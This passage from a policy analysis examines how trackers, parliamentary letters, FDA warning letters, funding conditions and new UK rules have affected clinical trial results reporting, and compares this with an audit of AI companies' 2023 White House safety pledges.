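France and Spain show that a sponsor can stay at the bottom of a public ranking for years and do almost nothing about it. The early timing also suggests that a ranking alone may not be enough. Seven months after the launch, Bruckner (2019) wrote in *Why British universities are now racing to post their clinical trial results* that only one major research university in continental Europe, Radboud in the Netherlands, had posted more than 20% of its due results. King's College London had meanwhile gone from 18% to 93% in half a year. Bruckner called the letters a "game changer".

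Reporting also rose where no parliament had intervened in this way. Dal-Ré and colleagues' counts imply a rise from about 6% to 43% among non-British sponsors. They think a campaign report in late 2019, which put German universities' compliance at 7%, may have helped in Germany. European regulators had also reminded sponsors of their duty in a joint letter that June. In Belgium, most of the gain came from one university, KU Leuven, which accounts for 82 of the 90 results. Published compliance figures seem to have worked best when somebody, not necessarily a member of parliament, took them to the people in charge.

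However, the other countries are a poor control group for Britain. British sponsors were already well ahead in January 2018, before either the European tracker or the letters. Bruckner points out that the main British funders of medical research had signed an international statement in 2017 committing them to check whether their grantees reported, which gave universities reason to worry about their grants. King's College improved sharply before the letters went out, but after the committee had started its inquiry.

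The testimony at the October hearing is more direct evidence, though it comes from only a handful of institutions. Nigel Brunskill, research director of the Leicester hospitals, described the letter as a shock: "There is nothing like being on 0% to focus people's attention." The 0% came from the tracker, but the letter brought it to his attention. Rupert Pearse of Queen Mary University of London said that one colleague had been working through the backlog for four years. The letter helped because staff could forward it to researchers who had seen earlier requests as "another moan about this week's issue".

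St George's, University of London, is the clearest case of a summons getting trial results reported after a ranking had failed to. Four days before the hearing, when the tracker had been running for 13 months, TranspariMED noted that all 11 of the university's due trials lacked results. The university's research director, Mark Cranmer, told the committee that reporting had reached 55% in the last week or so, which would be six of the 11 trials. Cranmer's team had begun chasing the lead investigators in March, after the letter, and none had replied.

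British universities improved much less where nobody was pressing them. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2021) covers trials that British universities had chosen to enter in the US registry and that had finished more than 13 months earlier. In October 2020, 1,468 of 1,634 (89.8%) had no results there. These included all 32 trials from St George's, a year after Cranmer had assured the committee of its total commitment to transparency. The law required results for almost none of these trials, and some may have had results in a journal or on another registry. Still, the contrast suggests that the universities were responding to a specific demand rather than changing their general habits. The contrast doesn't show which part of the demand mattered, because a legal duty, pressure from a committee and a suitable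 tracker were all missing for the trials in the US registry.

The British gains probably needed both the tracker and pressure from Lamb. Lamb could not have written to 41 universities about their individual records without the tracker, and most of them would probably have moved far more slowly if he had not pressed them. The people who published similar conclusions were not neutral, though. Goldacre and DeVito, who helped create the tracker, co-wrote the European comparison, and Bruckner, who had lobbied the committee, co-wrote both studies by Keestra and colleagues. Their involvement is more reason to question their explanation of the gains than their counts, which come from public data that anyone can check.

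### The American record

The US tracker had no equivalent of Lamb's letters in the period the audits cover, so it is a better guide to the effect of a list alone. It does not allow a before-and-after comparison, because it opened only a month after the first results under the Final Rule fell due. The on-time rate levelled off five months after the launch and had not improved by January 2021. The tracker may still have had some effect, since the rate might have fallen without it, but a large effect on punctuality is unlikely.

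That flat line can't fairly be compared with the British surge, because it shows an on-time rate and the British figures are any-time rates. The American any-time rate rose too. Across the whole European register, the any-time rate was 53.6% in January 2019, and *New study* (DeVito, 2024) reports just under 85% in early 2024. Trackers may be better suited to clearing backlogs than to enforcing deadlines. A trial is listed as overdue only after its sponsor has missed the deadline, so the embarrassment comes too late to get that report in on time.

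No controlled evidence settles whether public trackers get sponsors to report overdue results. Researchers have tested private reminders experimentally, but nobody appears to have randomly assigned some sponsors to a public ranking and left others off it. The trackers listed every sponsor at once, so there was no comparison group.

Nearly all the evidence of improvement also concerns universities and public hospitals, which depend on public money and must answer to parliamentary committees. On the European register, the ten largest companies had reported 98.8% of their due trials by May 2021, which left little room for improvement through naming them. Little is known about how companies respond to being named when they have a commercial reason to withhold a result, although they are the closer parallel to AI developers.

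### Errors and upkeep

Trackers publicly accuse sponsors, so they have to be accurate, and the software itself seems to make few mistakes. The Bennett Institute's *New Year Updates to the EU TrialsTracker* (2019) describes a coding error that a sponsor reported and the team corrected. It affected four of more than 8,000 due trials.

Wrong entries in the registers cause more trouble. The European register had no way to mark an approved trial that never began, so such a trial looked like one with hidden results. Jane Eddleston told the committee that the Manchester hospitals appeared to be at 34% when the true figure, allowing for trials that ended early, was nearly 80%. Barts Health, a London hospital trust, had five outstanding trials. Four belonged to people who had left, and Pearse believed the trials had never taken place but could not easily prove it. Sponsors could not fix such entries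 themselves because changes went through the medicines regulator, which had a backlog.

Some errors also favour sponsors. Dal-Ré and colleagues found contradictory or missing data in 48.9% of the trials of leading Italian sponsors, compared with 3.3% for British ones. Because the tracker cannot mark such trials as due, careless record-keeping can shorten a sponsor's overdue list. Keestra and colleagues noted in 2021 that the US tracker did not yet include trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, although a federal court had extended the reporting duty to them.

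Trackers also need continued funding. The tracker team has relied on grants from charities such as the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, and complained in 2019 that no major British funder offered money for this kind of work. Its first tracker, a prototype, has had no updates since April 2017, according to a notice on EBM DataLab's *Who's not sharing their trial results?* The American site was still running in November 2026, with a link for visitors to help fund it. The team had originally planned to update it daily, "resources permitting", but by then was scheduling weekly updates.

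## Warning letters and unused fines

The people who run a tracker can only name a sponsor that reports late, but the FDA can fine it. By July 2026 the agency had not fined anyone under the law and had relied on warning letters, which seem to work very well on the few sponsors that receive them.

### From a reminder to a fine

The FDA can respond to missing trial results in four steps. The agency added the first, a mass reminder, in 2026. Its *Civil Money Penalties Relating to the ClinicalTrials.gov Data Bank* (2020) sets out the other three.

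1. The FDA e-mails a reminder to sponsors whose results appear to be missing, without reviewing each trial by hand.
2. It sends a pre-notice by registered post or courier. This letter describes a possible violation and asks the sponsor to deal with it within 30 days, after which the FDA looks at the trial again.
3. If the FDA concludes that the sponsor has broken the law, it issues a notice of noncompliance. It publishes this formal finding on its website, and NIH adds a notice to the trial's registry entry. The sponsor then has another 30 days to comply.
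4. If the results are still missing, the FDA can seek a civil money penalty, a fine that needs no criminal conviction.

Congress capped fines at $10,000 for all violations in a single proceeding, plus $10,000 for each day a violation continues beyond 30 days after a formal notice. Both caps rise with inflation, and the US health department's rule *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) puts each at $15,107.

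Suppose a sponsor's results for one trial are 200 days overdue. If the daily fine ran from the due date, the sponsor would owe up to 200 × $15,107 = $3,021,400. But the daily fine starts only 30 days after a formal notice, so a sponsor that has received no notice owes at most $15,107, however late it is. Even if the FDA delivered a pre-notice on the day the results fell due and a formal notice 30 days later, the daily fine would start after day 60 and run for 140 days, for a maximum of $15,107 + (140 × $15,107) = $2,130,087. The FDA must also consider the gravity of the violation and the sponsor's ability to pay, so the actual fine could be much lower.

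Estimates of the fines the government has forgone can therefore be misleading. Long and Fox put the total at more than $45 billion by March 2023. The FDA had sent four formal notices by then, each about one trial, so it could not have charged the daily fine for any other trial.

This design gives sponsors little financial reason to hurry. A sponsor can ignore the deadline, the reminder and the pre-notice, post its results within 30 days of the formal notice, and risk no more than $15,107.

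The steps also take much longer than the 30-day periods suggest. On 17 March 2026, the FDA signed a pre-notice to the Canadian company Duchesnay about a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents. This was nearly four years after Duchesnay had last entered results in the registry's system, in June 2022, without ever completing the submission. The FDA sent the next letter in October, about seven months after the pre-notice, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

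### How sponsors responded

The best evidence on the letters comes from Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*. They used freedom-of-information requests to obtain all 58 pre-notices the FDA issued from 2013 to late April 2021. One concerned a missing registration and 57 concerned missing results. By mid-August 2021, more than 90% of those 57 recipients had reported. Those who reported took a median of about three weeks from letter to submission.

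The study had no control group, and the FDA had chosen whom to warn. Some of the recipients would have reported anyway, since overdue results keep arriving for years after a deadline. But they arrive slowly, so coincidence is unlikely to explain why so many sponsors reported within weeks of a letter.

The drug company Acceleron completed a trial in June 2017 and ignored a pre-notice in July 2020 (Craven, 2021, *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*). In April 2021 it received the first formal notice the FDA had ever issued under the law, and it reported the trial's results within a month. The next two sponsors to receive a formal notice also reported within a month. The letters probably caused most of the reporting that followed them.

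It is less clear whether other sponsors would respond as well. In its 2020 guidance, the FDA tells staff to concentrate on riskier products, important public health needs and sponsors with a record of violations. If staff had followed it, the recipients might have been harder to persuade than the average late sponsor, and the 90% would understate how effective letters can be. But Ramachandran told Craven that there wasn't "any kind of rhyme or reason" to the selection. The FDA sent the letters in two waves, in 2013–14 and from 2020, mostly to companies. It sent none to federal agencies, although government bodies had the lowest on-time rate in the *Lancet* audit.

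Some sponsors cannot respond to a letter. The FDA (2024) has closed cases without obtaining results when, for example, the responsible company had gone out of business.

### How rarely the FDA writes

*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reported that by 24 April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA sent 174 of those pre-notices in the five years after the Ramachandran study's cut-off, or about 35 a year. The Bennett Institute's tracker listed 5,652 overdue trials in April 2025, so at that rate each trial has roughly a 0.6% chance of drawing a pre-notice in a given year.

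NIH also writes to some late sponsors, but the penalty it threatens is the loss of grant money. Its grants office has sent more than 300 letters about potential noncompliance to the institutions it funds, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of US academic centres.

The first eight formal notices went to five companies, two individual doctors and a foundation. FDA lists them on its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties, where the column for fines was still empty in July 2026. If the October letters to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma were both formal notices, the total is at least ten. Neither company could have owed a daily fine before November, because each would have had 30 days to comply first.

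A few letters could still be enough if each one frightened other sponsors into reporting. Long and Fox looked for that effect around the first formal notice, which the FDA publicised in April 2021. The on-time reporting rate rose from 40.7% before that month to 42.3% after it, a small but statistically significant increase. Without a comparison group, Long and Fox could not separate the notice's effect from that of other changes, such as sponsors' recovery from the early pandemic. Around another notice they examined, the rate fell from 41.4% to 40.4%. If the formal notices deterred sponsors who had not received one, the effect was slight.

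### The e-mails of March 2026

The FDA described its mass e-mails of 30 March 2026 as an "extra step" before it considers regulatory action. It did not give Al-Faruque (2026) details of the messages for *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*.

Whether a reminder works should depend on why the results are missing. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise sponsors, accept that a few sponsors may hide results, but say that most failures they see come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over whose job it is to report. Stephanie Agu and Heidi Gertner of the law firm Hogan Lovells told Al-Faruque that sponsors often do not know about the duty, or think first about publishing in a journal.

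These lawyers have an obvious interest in presenting their clients as forgetful. But the quick response to pre-notices gives their account some support, because a company determined to bury a result would probably have held out for longer than three weeks. Such a company might also have responded quickly because it decided the result was no longer worth a dispute with its regulator. A reminder should help a sponsor that has lost track of a deadline, but not one that is hiding a result, since that sponsor already knows what it owes.

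Bruckner supports the e-mails and had recommended the approach to the FDA. He argues, in TranspariMED's account, that "simple nudges" from European regulators have repeatedly increased reporting. But Christopher Morten, an academic and co-author of the 2021 study of pre-notices, told the *New York Times* that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania said the FDA should "just drop the hammer on this" and impose fines.

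Morten's doubts are consistent with the study's results. A pre-notice names one trial, gives the date after which the FDA will check it again, and warns of a fine or even prosecution. An automated message to thousands of people may be less alarming, particularly when the sender has never fined anyone.

There is still no public figure for how many results the e-mails produced. TranspariMED planned to request the list of recipients, check how many of the missing results had appeared and name the sponsors that had not reported. That would show how many recipients complied, but not how many would have done so without the message. The FDA could easily have estimated the second number by e-mailing a random half of the sponsors first and the rest three months later, but it sent all the messages on a single day. The October letter to Duchesnay was not a follow-up to the e-mails, since the company's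 pre-notice came 13 days before them.

### Reminders in Europe and in economics

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator, uses a registry that automatically messages trial sponsors before results are due, on the due date and afterwards (Bruckner 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*). Since the summer of 2026, sponsors have also been able to receive these reminders by email. The EMA also informs national regulators about late trials, because they enforce the law. A few months earlier, one of these regulators had told TranspariMED that it could not identify overdue results.

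The early reminder is the most useful difference from American practice, because pre-notices and trackers' overdue lists come only after the deadline.

According to the EMA's latest figures, under 10% of trials with results due were missing them. That looks far better than the American record, but it does not show that the reminders work, because Bruckner gives no comparable rate from before they began. An independent dashboard built in Poland also shows a different compliance rate, perhaps because its makers cannot see which sponsors have extensions. An academic study that TranspariMED discussed in May 2026 found that half of drug trials in Europe were violating a new transparency law. That finding and the EMA's figure could both be true if many sponsors report late or upload incomplete documents. Bruckner notes that regulators do not appear to check whether the documents contain everything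 the law requires, and that earlier research found some without basic outcome data. The EMA's system also seems to have no point at which reminders escalate to a formal warning.

A randomised experiment in economics gives cleaner evidence that contacting researchers can cause them to report. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) examined 317 studies that economists had registered between 2015 and 2017, with 5,057 hypotheses stated in advance. Eight to nine years later, only 42% of the hypotheses had public results. The team then tested different ways of recovering the missing results.

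Engaging directly with a study's authors raised the share of hypotheses with available results by 6.2 percentage points. Raising authors' awareness of the problem had no significant effect by itself, and adding research assistance to direct engagement brought no further improvement. Direct engagement also cut the share of hypotheses with neither a result nor an explanation by 16.4 points. Most of that reduction must have come from authors explaining why a result was missing. Such explanations would help a regulator distinguish hidden results from trials that never took place.

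The 6.2-point gain in results is modest. About 58% of hypotheses were missing results, so the gain amounts to roughly one missing result in nine, whereas more than nine in ten recipients of pre-notices reported. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the economists' studies were many years old and no regulator was threatening the economists with a fine, while the FDA was writing to organisations with a legal duty to report. The contrast is what one would expect if the legal threat in a pre-notice prompts much of the reporting, although the FDA's choice of recipients could also explain part of it.

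The experiment also bears on the dispute between Makary and the lawyers. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found little evidence that studies that detected no effect were disproportionately missing, so the gap in economics seems to be due more to neglect than to concealment. This may not be true of commercial trials, because a drug company has more money at stake in a bad result than an economist does.

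### Why the FDA does not fine

The FDA explained its reluctance to fine in its answer to a citizen petition, a formal request that a federal agency take some action. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, filed the petition in February 2023. UAEM (2023) asked the FDA to enforce the reporting rules more often, publish new guidance on its priorities and make its pre-notices public. It also asked for at least 250 pre-notices a year until compliance improved, and fines for sponsors that still refused to comply after a formal notice.

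The FDA agreed to publish the pre-notices, all of which it had already posted in December 2023. Political pressure may have helped. UAEM (2024) reports that the FDA acted within a week of replying to Neal Dunn, a member of Congress who had written to the commissioner supporting the petition's proposals.

In February 2024 the FDA refused the other main demands. It first gave a legal reason, the Supreme Court's holding in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that an agency generally has absolute discretion over whether to take enforcement action. That holding explains why campaigners cannot easily force the FDA to fine a sponsor, but not why the FDA would choose not to fine one.

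The FDA's practical reasons for not using fines concern the work they require. To impose a fine, the agency must show that a violation is more likely than not, which means gathering all the evidence and choosing witnesses before it files a case. The sponsor can demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, and the losing side can appeal to a board within the health department. A sponsor that loses there can appeal to a federal court. Staff must also check by hand that the law covers the trial, which takes time from other work, such as evaluating inspections of the people who run trials.

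These costs are a good argument against trying to fine thousands of sponsors, but a weaker one against fining a sponsor that has ignored a formal notice, because by then the FDA has already reviewed the trial and found a violation. By December 2023, however, the FDA had issued only five formal notices, and it considered all five cases resolved. The fines went unused partly because so few sponsors had received a notice they could be fined for ignoring.

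The FDA also argued that its existing approach was effective. Pre-notices do seem to work on their recipients, and Califf and colleagues make the same case for sending letters in stages. The FDA's other evidence is less persuasive. It had carried out more than 430 inspections since 2017 and found few reporting violations. But these inspections generally follow a complaint or an application to test or sell a product, so they do not sample all sponsors equally. Fewer than 5% of the agency's pre-notices had come from inspections and complaints, and staff found most of the suspected violations by analysing registry data and the agency's own records.

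The FDA added that missing registry results matter less for approved products, because the label and the agency's published reviews draw on much fuller data. That is a reasonable basis for the agency's stated policy of putting unapproved products first. But those documents do not help a doctor who wants the results of a trial the FDA never reviewed, such as a university's study of a new use for an old drug.

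The main omission from the FDA's answer is how a fine might deter the thousands of other sponsors with overdue results. The agency counted the cost of pursuing one sponsor but did not discuss this effect. Fernandez Lynch's call for fines makes the most sense if the effect is large. Nobody can measure it until the FDA fines someone. The weak response to the first formal notice gives little guidance, because sponsors may react differently once a company has had to pay.

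Ramachandran and colleagues had proposed cheaper changes in 2021. They suggested that the FDA use NIH's existing list of problem trials, and that Congress fund enforcement, since the 2007 law had given the agencies new duties without new money. They also wanted every pre-notice to state when a formal notice would follow, and every formal notice to give a timetable for fines. More than four years later, the FDA sent Duchesnay a pre-notice that still gave no such dates. The agency wrote that it would look at the trial again after 30 days, and that the company "may" then receive a formal notice.

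## Making publication, approval or funding depend on reporting

A regulator has to build a case against a sponsor before fining it. Journals, funders and regulators can also use a simpler sanction by withholding publication, funding or approval until the sponsor reports.

### The journals' registration rule

In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone in it. Its member journals were not supposed to publish trials that broke this rule. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018) report in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* that registrations rose after the rule took effect. US law required registration for only a small number of trials at the time, so the journals' rule probably caused much of the increase.

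The rule worked partly because of its timing. Before a trial starts, the sponsor does not know whether the result will be good, so it has a reason to register in case it later wants to publish. If the result is disappointing, the trial is already on a public registry, and outsiders can see that the results are missing. Trackers of overdue results all depend on these registry entries.

Compliance was voluntary, though, and journals could still publish unregistered trials. The rule also did not require anyone to post results. Kirillova (2012), in *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, counted 65,937 completed trials in the US registry at the start of 2012, of which only 4,496 (6.8%) had posted results. The law did not require results for most of them. Once a trial is complete, journals have little power over a sponsor that wants to withhold the results,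 because the sponsor does not need to publish them.

The Medical Research Council (MRC), a British funder, has also had more success getting trials registered than getting their results reported. It can suspend a trial's funding if researchers have not entered the trial in an approved registry within 12 months of its start (MRC, 2025). Since the MRC introduced these suspensions in February 2020, 98% of trials have complied with its registration policy. Over the whole period of its latest audit, only 73% complied, according to MRC's *Review of clinical trials*, although researchers had registered every trial somewhere.

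The suspension lasts only until the researchers register, so it puts no pressure on them to report results. The MRC expects results within 24 months of a trial's end. Of 58 trials that had ended by the end of 2022, 45% reported within 12 months and another 26% within 24, according to the MRC. Registering a trial is much less work than analysing and writing up its results, so the threat to funding may explain only part of the difference between registration and reporting rates.

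### Results behind new drug approvals

Companies have a much better record of reporting the trials that support a drug's approval. Zou and colleagues examined the 142 trials that the FDA used to judge the effectiveness of the 37 new neurological and psychiatric drugs it approved from 2005 to 2014. FDAAA, the 2007 reporting law, applied to 41 of the trials, and all 41 had results in the registry. Companies had posted results for 32 of them (78%) within 30 days of the drug's approval, the deadline that Zou and colleagues applied. Only 10 of the 101 trials that were too early for the law had results in the registry.

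Journal articles also became more reliable. Zou and colleagues compared each article with the FDA's published review of the trial. Researchers had accurately published all 72 older trials with positive results. Of the 29 older trials with negative or unclear results, 10 had no article and seven had an article with a misleading interpretation. Only six of the newer trials had negative or unclear results. Researchers published all six, one of them misleadingly.

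The jump from 10% to 100% exaggerates the law's effect. The registry did not accept results until 2008, so many sponsors of older trials could not have posted theirs promptly. Academics were campaigning for openness in the same years. The newer group is small, comes from one field of medicine and includes only drugs that won approval. Sponsors of drugs that failed may have had more to hide.

This isn't clear evidence for withholding approval either, because the FDA did not threaten to withhold it. In April 2023 the agency told a member of Congress that a failure to report would not stop it from approving a product, according to UAEM's *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States*. UAEM, a campaign group, argues that the law requires companies to comply before approval. In practice, approval set the deadline for reporting, and companies could have missed it without losing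 approval. They may have reported because they had little left to conceal, since the FDA publishes its reviews of the trials behind an approval. A company launching a drug also has staff who deal with the agency regularly and know its deadlines.

More recent figures look worse. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, studied drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average delay before results appeared was more than a year throughout the period they measured. For randomised trials, the average time from primary completion to posting was 841 days in 2016 and peaked at 1,226 days in 2020.

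These averages are consistent with the earlier finding because the two teams counted from different dates. Suppose a company finishes a trial in March 2017, wins approval in March 2019 and posts the results three weeks later. Zou and colleagues would count those results as prompt, while Narayan and colleagues would record a delay of more than two years. The delay might also be legal, since a company can get extra time for a product that the FDA has not yet approved.

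The newer study also covers all 6,763 registered studies linked to the drugs. Universities and other bodies ran many of these, and the FDA did not rely on them. It leaves out studies with no posted results, so its averages exclude the worst cases.

Even a legal delay in posting results can leave doctors short of evidence when they start prescribing a new drug. Kaplan, Koong and Irvin (2023), in *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*, found that sponsors of 46 drugs had completed an average of 5.8 studies per drug before approval but had posted results for only 1.4. For 33 of the drugs, at least one new result appeared in the nine months after approval.

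Kaplan and colleagues speculate that companies had held back results that did not clearly support their case. However, results would also have come in a burst after approval if many sponsors had legally delayed reporting until then. They add that 13 of the drugs still had no posted results after five years. That cannot be right, because they found that only nine drugs had no posted results before approval, so no more than nine could have had none five years later.

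### Studies the FDA orders after approval

The FDA often approves a drug on the condition that the company will study it further once it is on sale. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026), an analysis of federal records for KFF Health News, reports that many of these studies are behind schedule or overdue.

One example is Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. Some FDA experts opposed its approval, partly because the manufacturer had supplied only limited safety data. The agency approved it in 2021 and ordered a multi-year study of its side effects, including liver damage. By the autumn of 2025 the manufacturer had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that it thought the drug had possibly or probably caused.

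A company with an application before the FDA has a strong reason to give the agency the data it asks for. Once the drug is approved, the company can sell it whether or not it finishes the follow-up study, and every month of delay postpones a result that might hurt sales. The FDA can still threaten to withdraw approval, but withdrawal would take the drug from patients who may be benefiting from it. The agency proposed withdrawing approval of Tavneos in April 2026, after patients had been taking the drug for years. A government that let AI companies release a model first and report on it later would have a similar problem.

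The comparison with missing trial results is loose, because a company that has not finished a study has nothing to report yet. Some delays may also have innocent causes, since it is hard to find 300 patients with a rare disease, and those who can already get the drug on prescription have less reason to join a study.

Congress has since tried to get part of the work done before approval. According to Narayan and colleagues, a 2022 law includes requirements that confirmatory studies be under way when the FDA grants accelerated approval, a faster route to market that can rely on early signs of benefit. This gives the company a reason to start the study, but not necessarily to finish it on time.

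### Why the NIH rarely withheld grants

Research funders can apply pressure repeatedly, because most researchers will need another grant. US law requires a federal agency to check that a grantee has submitted any overdue trial results before it releases the rest of a grant or awards a new one. If results are missing, the agency must give the grantee 30 days to submit them.

*The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial* (2022), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines whether NIH made sure that its researchers reported their results. It covers all 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020. NIH's own scientists ran half of them, and outside institutions such as universities and hospitals ran the rest.

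| Results | NIH's own trials | Outside trials | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Late | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Not submitted | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 36 | 36 | 72 |

NIH began reminding its own scientists about six months before the deadline, and it sent notices to 15 of the 16 internal teams that missed it. Outside researchers got no advance reminder, and only one of the 21 outside teams that missed the deadline received a notice from NIH's central grants policy office.

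This may help explain why 31 of the in-house trials eventually reported, compared with 16 of the outside ones. But the in-house scientists were also NIH employees, so they had other reasons to do as the agency asked. Even with the reminders, almost half of their trials missed the deadline. Researchers told NIH that the registry's system was hard to use and that they had to enter results in a different format from the one in their original proposals.

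NIH had not withheld grant money from any of the outside teams. An official told the auditors that doing so would halt funding to the entire institution, and that NIH preferred to work with university staff to get the results submitted. The wording of the law is partly responsible, because it refers to future grants to the same grantee, which is usually a university. One late researcher could in principle cost hundreds of colleagues their funding. According to HHS OIG, 21 of the 37 teams that missed the deadline began another NIH-funded trial before submitting the overdue results.

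NIH changed its procedures during and after the audit. In January 2022 it adopted a policy under which its own scientists can lose approval for future trials, receive a poor annual evaluation or, in extreme cases, lose their jobs. Later that year, NIH told the auditors that all its in-house teams with results due had since reported them.

For outside researchers, NIH set up a computer system that automatically checks for missing registrations and results when a grantee submits its annual progress report. If any are missing, the agency withholds the next instalment of the grant until the grantee has dealt with them. This is a more practical sanction than cutting off a whole university, because it affects only the project that is late. However, results are not due until a year after primary completion, and by then some grants will have no instalments left to withhold.

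In March 2023, the auditors accepted that NIH had carried out all their recommendations (HHS OIG). A month later, according to UAEM, NIH withheld approval of new research from two lead investigators with overdue results. UAEM knew of only two cases in which NIH had withheld grant money. That number could be low because the automatic check now gets researchers to report before they lose anything, or because NIH is still reluctant to use the sanction. Repeating the 2022 audit would help show which explanation is right.

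### Britain's 2026 rules

British regulators can now refuse to approve a sponsor's next trial if the sponsor has not reported an earlier one. Amended regulations on trials of medicines gave them this power on 28 April 2026. Collett (2026) sets out sponsors' new duties in *Clinical trials regulations*, written for the Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees the ethical review of research. A sponsor must register a trial before the first participant consents or within 90 days of approval, whichever comes first. It must publish a summary of the results in the same registry within 12 months of the trial's end. For new trials, it must also offer participants a plain-language summary.

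A sponsor cannot satisfy the rules by publishing the results on its own website and adding a link to the registry, according to HRA's *Publishing trial results*. The rules also cover phase 1 trials, which US law exempts, although sponsors automatically have 30 months after the trial ends to report results if it involves only healthy volunteers.

The British deadline is looser than the American one in one respect, because it runs from the end of the whole trial rather than from primary completion. The sponsor of a cancer trial that ends with five years of follow-up can therefore wait until a year after the follow-up ends to report the results, even if it measured the main outcome at six months.

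A sponsor that fails to register a trial or publish its results commits an offence. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, first seeks compliance through inspections and can then issue infringement notices. It treats prosecution as a last resort, according to its *Clinical Trials Regulations enforcement provisions*.

The power to refuse a new trial could matter more than the threat of prosecution, because the regulator has to decide on each application anyway and does not need to go to court. But the power is discretionary, and the government's guidance, *Clinical trials for medicines*, states only that the regulator "can take into account" a sponsor's outstanding failures. A sponsor can also clear its record by publishing late, so it may treat its next application as the real deadline.

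That would still be an improvement for a drug company that applies several times a year, but it would do little about a sponsor that runs one trial and never applies again. In the American audits, small sponsors reported on time far less often than large ones.

The regulator may also hesitate for the same reason as NIH. A university is often the legal sponsor of its researchers' trials, so one team's missing results could block a colleague's unrelated trial and keep out patients who hoped to join it. But that risk could also give university managers a reason to press the late team for its results, as some did after the parliamentary committee's letters.

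Many sponsors will have to change their habits. For two thirds of the British trials that finished in 2023, sponsors had not published results or had not told the HRA that they had, according to the HRA's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026), so the share of trials without published results may be lower. The new duty to publish results applies only to trials that end on or after 28 April 2026. The first deadlines therefore fall in late April 2027, and the regulator cannot refuse anyone a trial for missing one until then.

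## The White House and Seoul pledges

The White House set up no way to check whether AI companies kept the pledges they made to it in 2023. AI also had no registry like the one for clinical trials, so nobody could write a program to find overdue reports. Wang and colleagues checked by hand, in the first comprehensive audit of the pledges.

### The audit of the White House pledge

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, all taken from the official wording, and scored 16 companies on each. They counted only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

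Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. This is only moderate agreement, since scoring by coin toss would produce matches about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came bottom with four. The scores of nine of the companies show that a high total did not always go with good public reporting:

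| Company | All 30 indicators | Public reporting | Credit for reporting safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 5 of 7 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 7 of 7 | Yes |
| Google | 76.7% | 6 of 7 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 5 of 7 | No |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 6 of 7 | Yes |
| Meta | 66.7% | 5 of 7 | Yes |
| IBM | 53.3% | 6 of 7 | No |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 6 of 7 | No |
| Apple | 13.3% | 1 of 7 | No |

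The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. Companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than those that signed that September (69.0% versus 44.6%).

These scores do not show that the pledge changed companies' behavior, because Wang and colleagues had no earlier scores for comparison. They also suspect that the July group's ordinary practices were already closer to the commitments.

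### What the companies reported

Companies averaged 64% on the public-reporting promise, second only to their average on watermarking, the labelling of AI-made images and sound. Four of the promise's seven indicators cover a model's capabilities, its limitations, and its appropriate and inappropriate uses, much of which a company would tell its customers anyway. Companies met about 85% of these indicators, but little more than a third of the other three, which cover safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing.

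Each of the 16 companies reported its model's capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five earned credit for reporting safety evaluations.

Even that result may overstate the companies' compliance, because none of the seven indicators concerns timing. A report published months after a model's release would earn full credit. The audit also covers only one flagship model per company at one point in time. Google met six of the seven indicators, but less than three months after the cut-off date it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

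An earlier, less formal check had similar results. According to Wang and colleagues, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories a year after the pledge how they had kept it, and all but Inflection answered. The magazine found evidence of progress on adversarial testing and watermarking, but less on public reporting.

### What a zero means

A zero means that Wang and colleagues didn't find sufficient public evidence that a company had kept that part of its promise. The company may have done the work without saying so. This is a serious limitation for most of the pledge, because the companies promised to act, not to publish proof. For example, eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights, but Wang and colleagues accept that describing such security in full could undermine it. They give the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in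 another, apparently because they gave Palantir zero in one count and full marks in the other.

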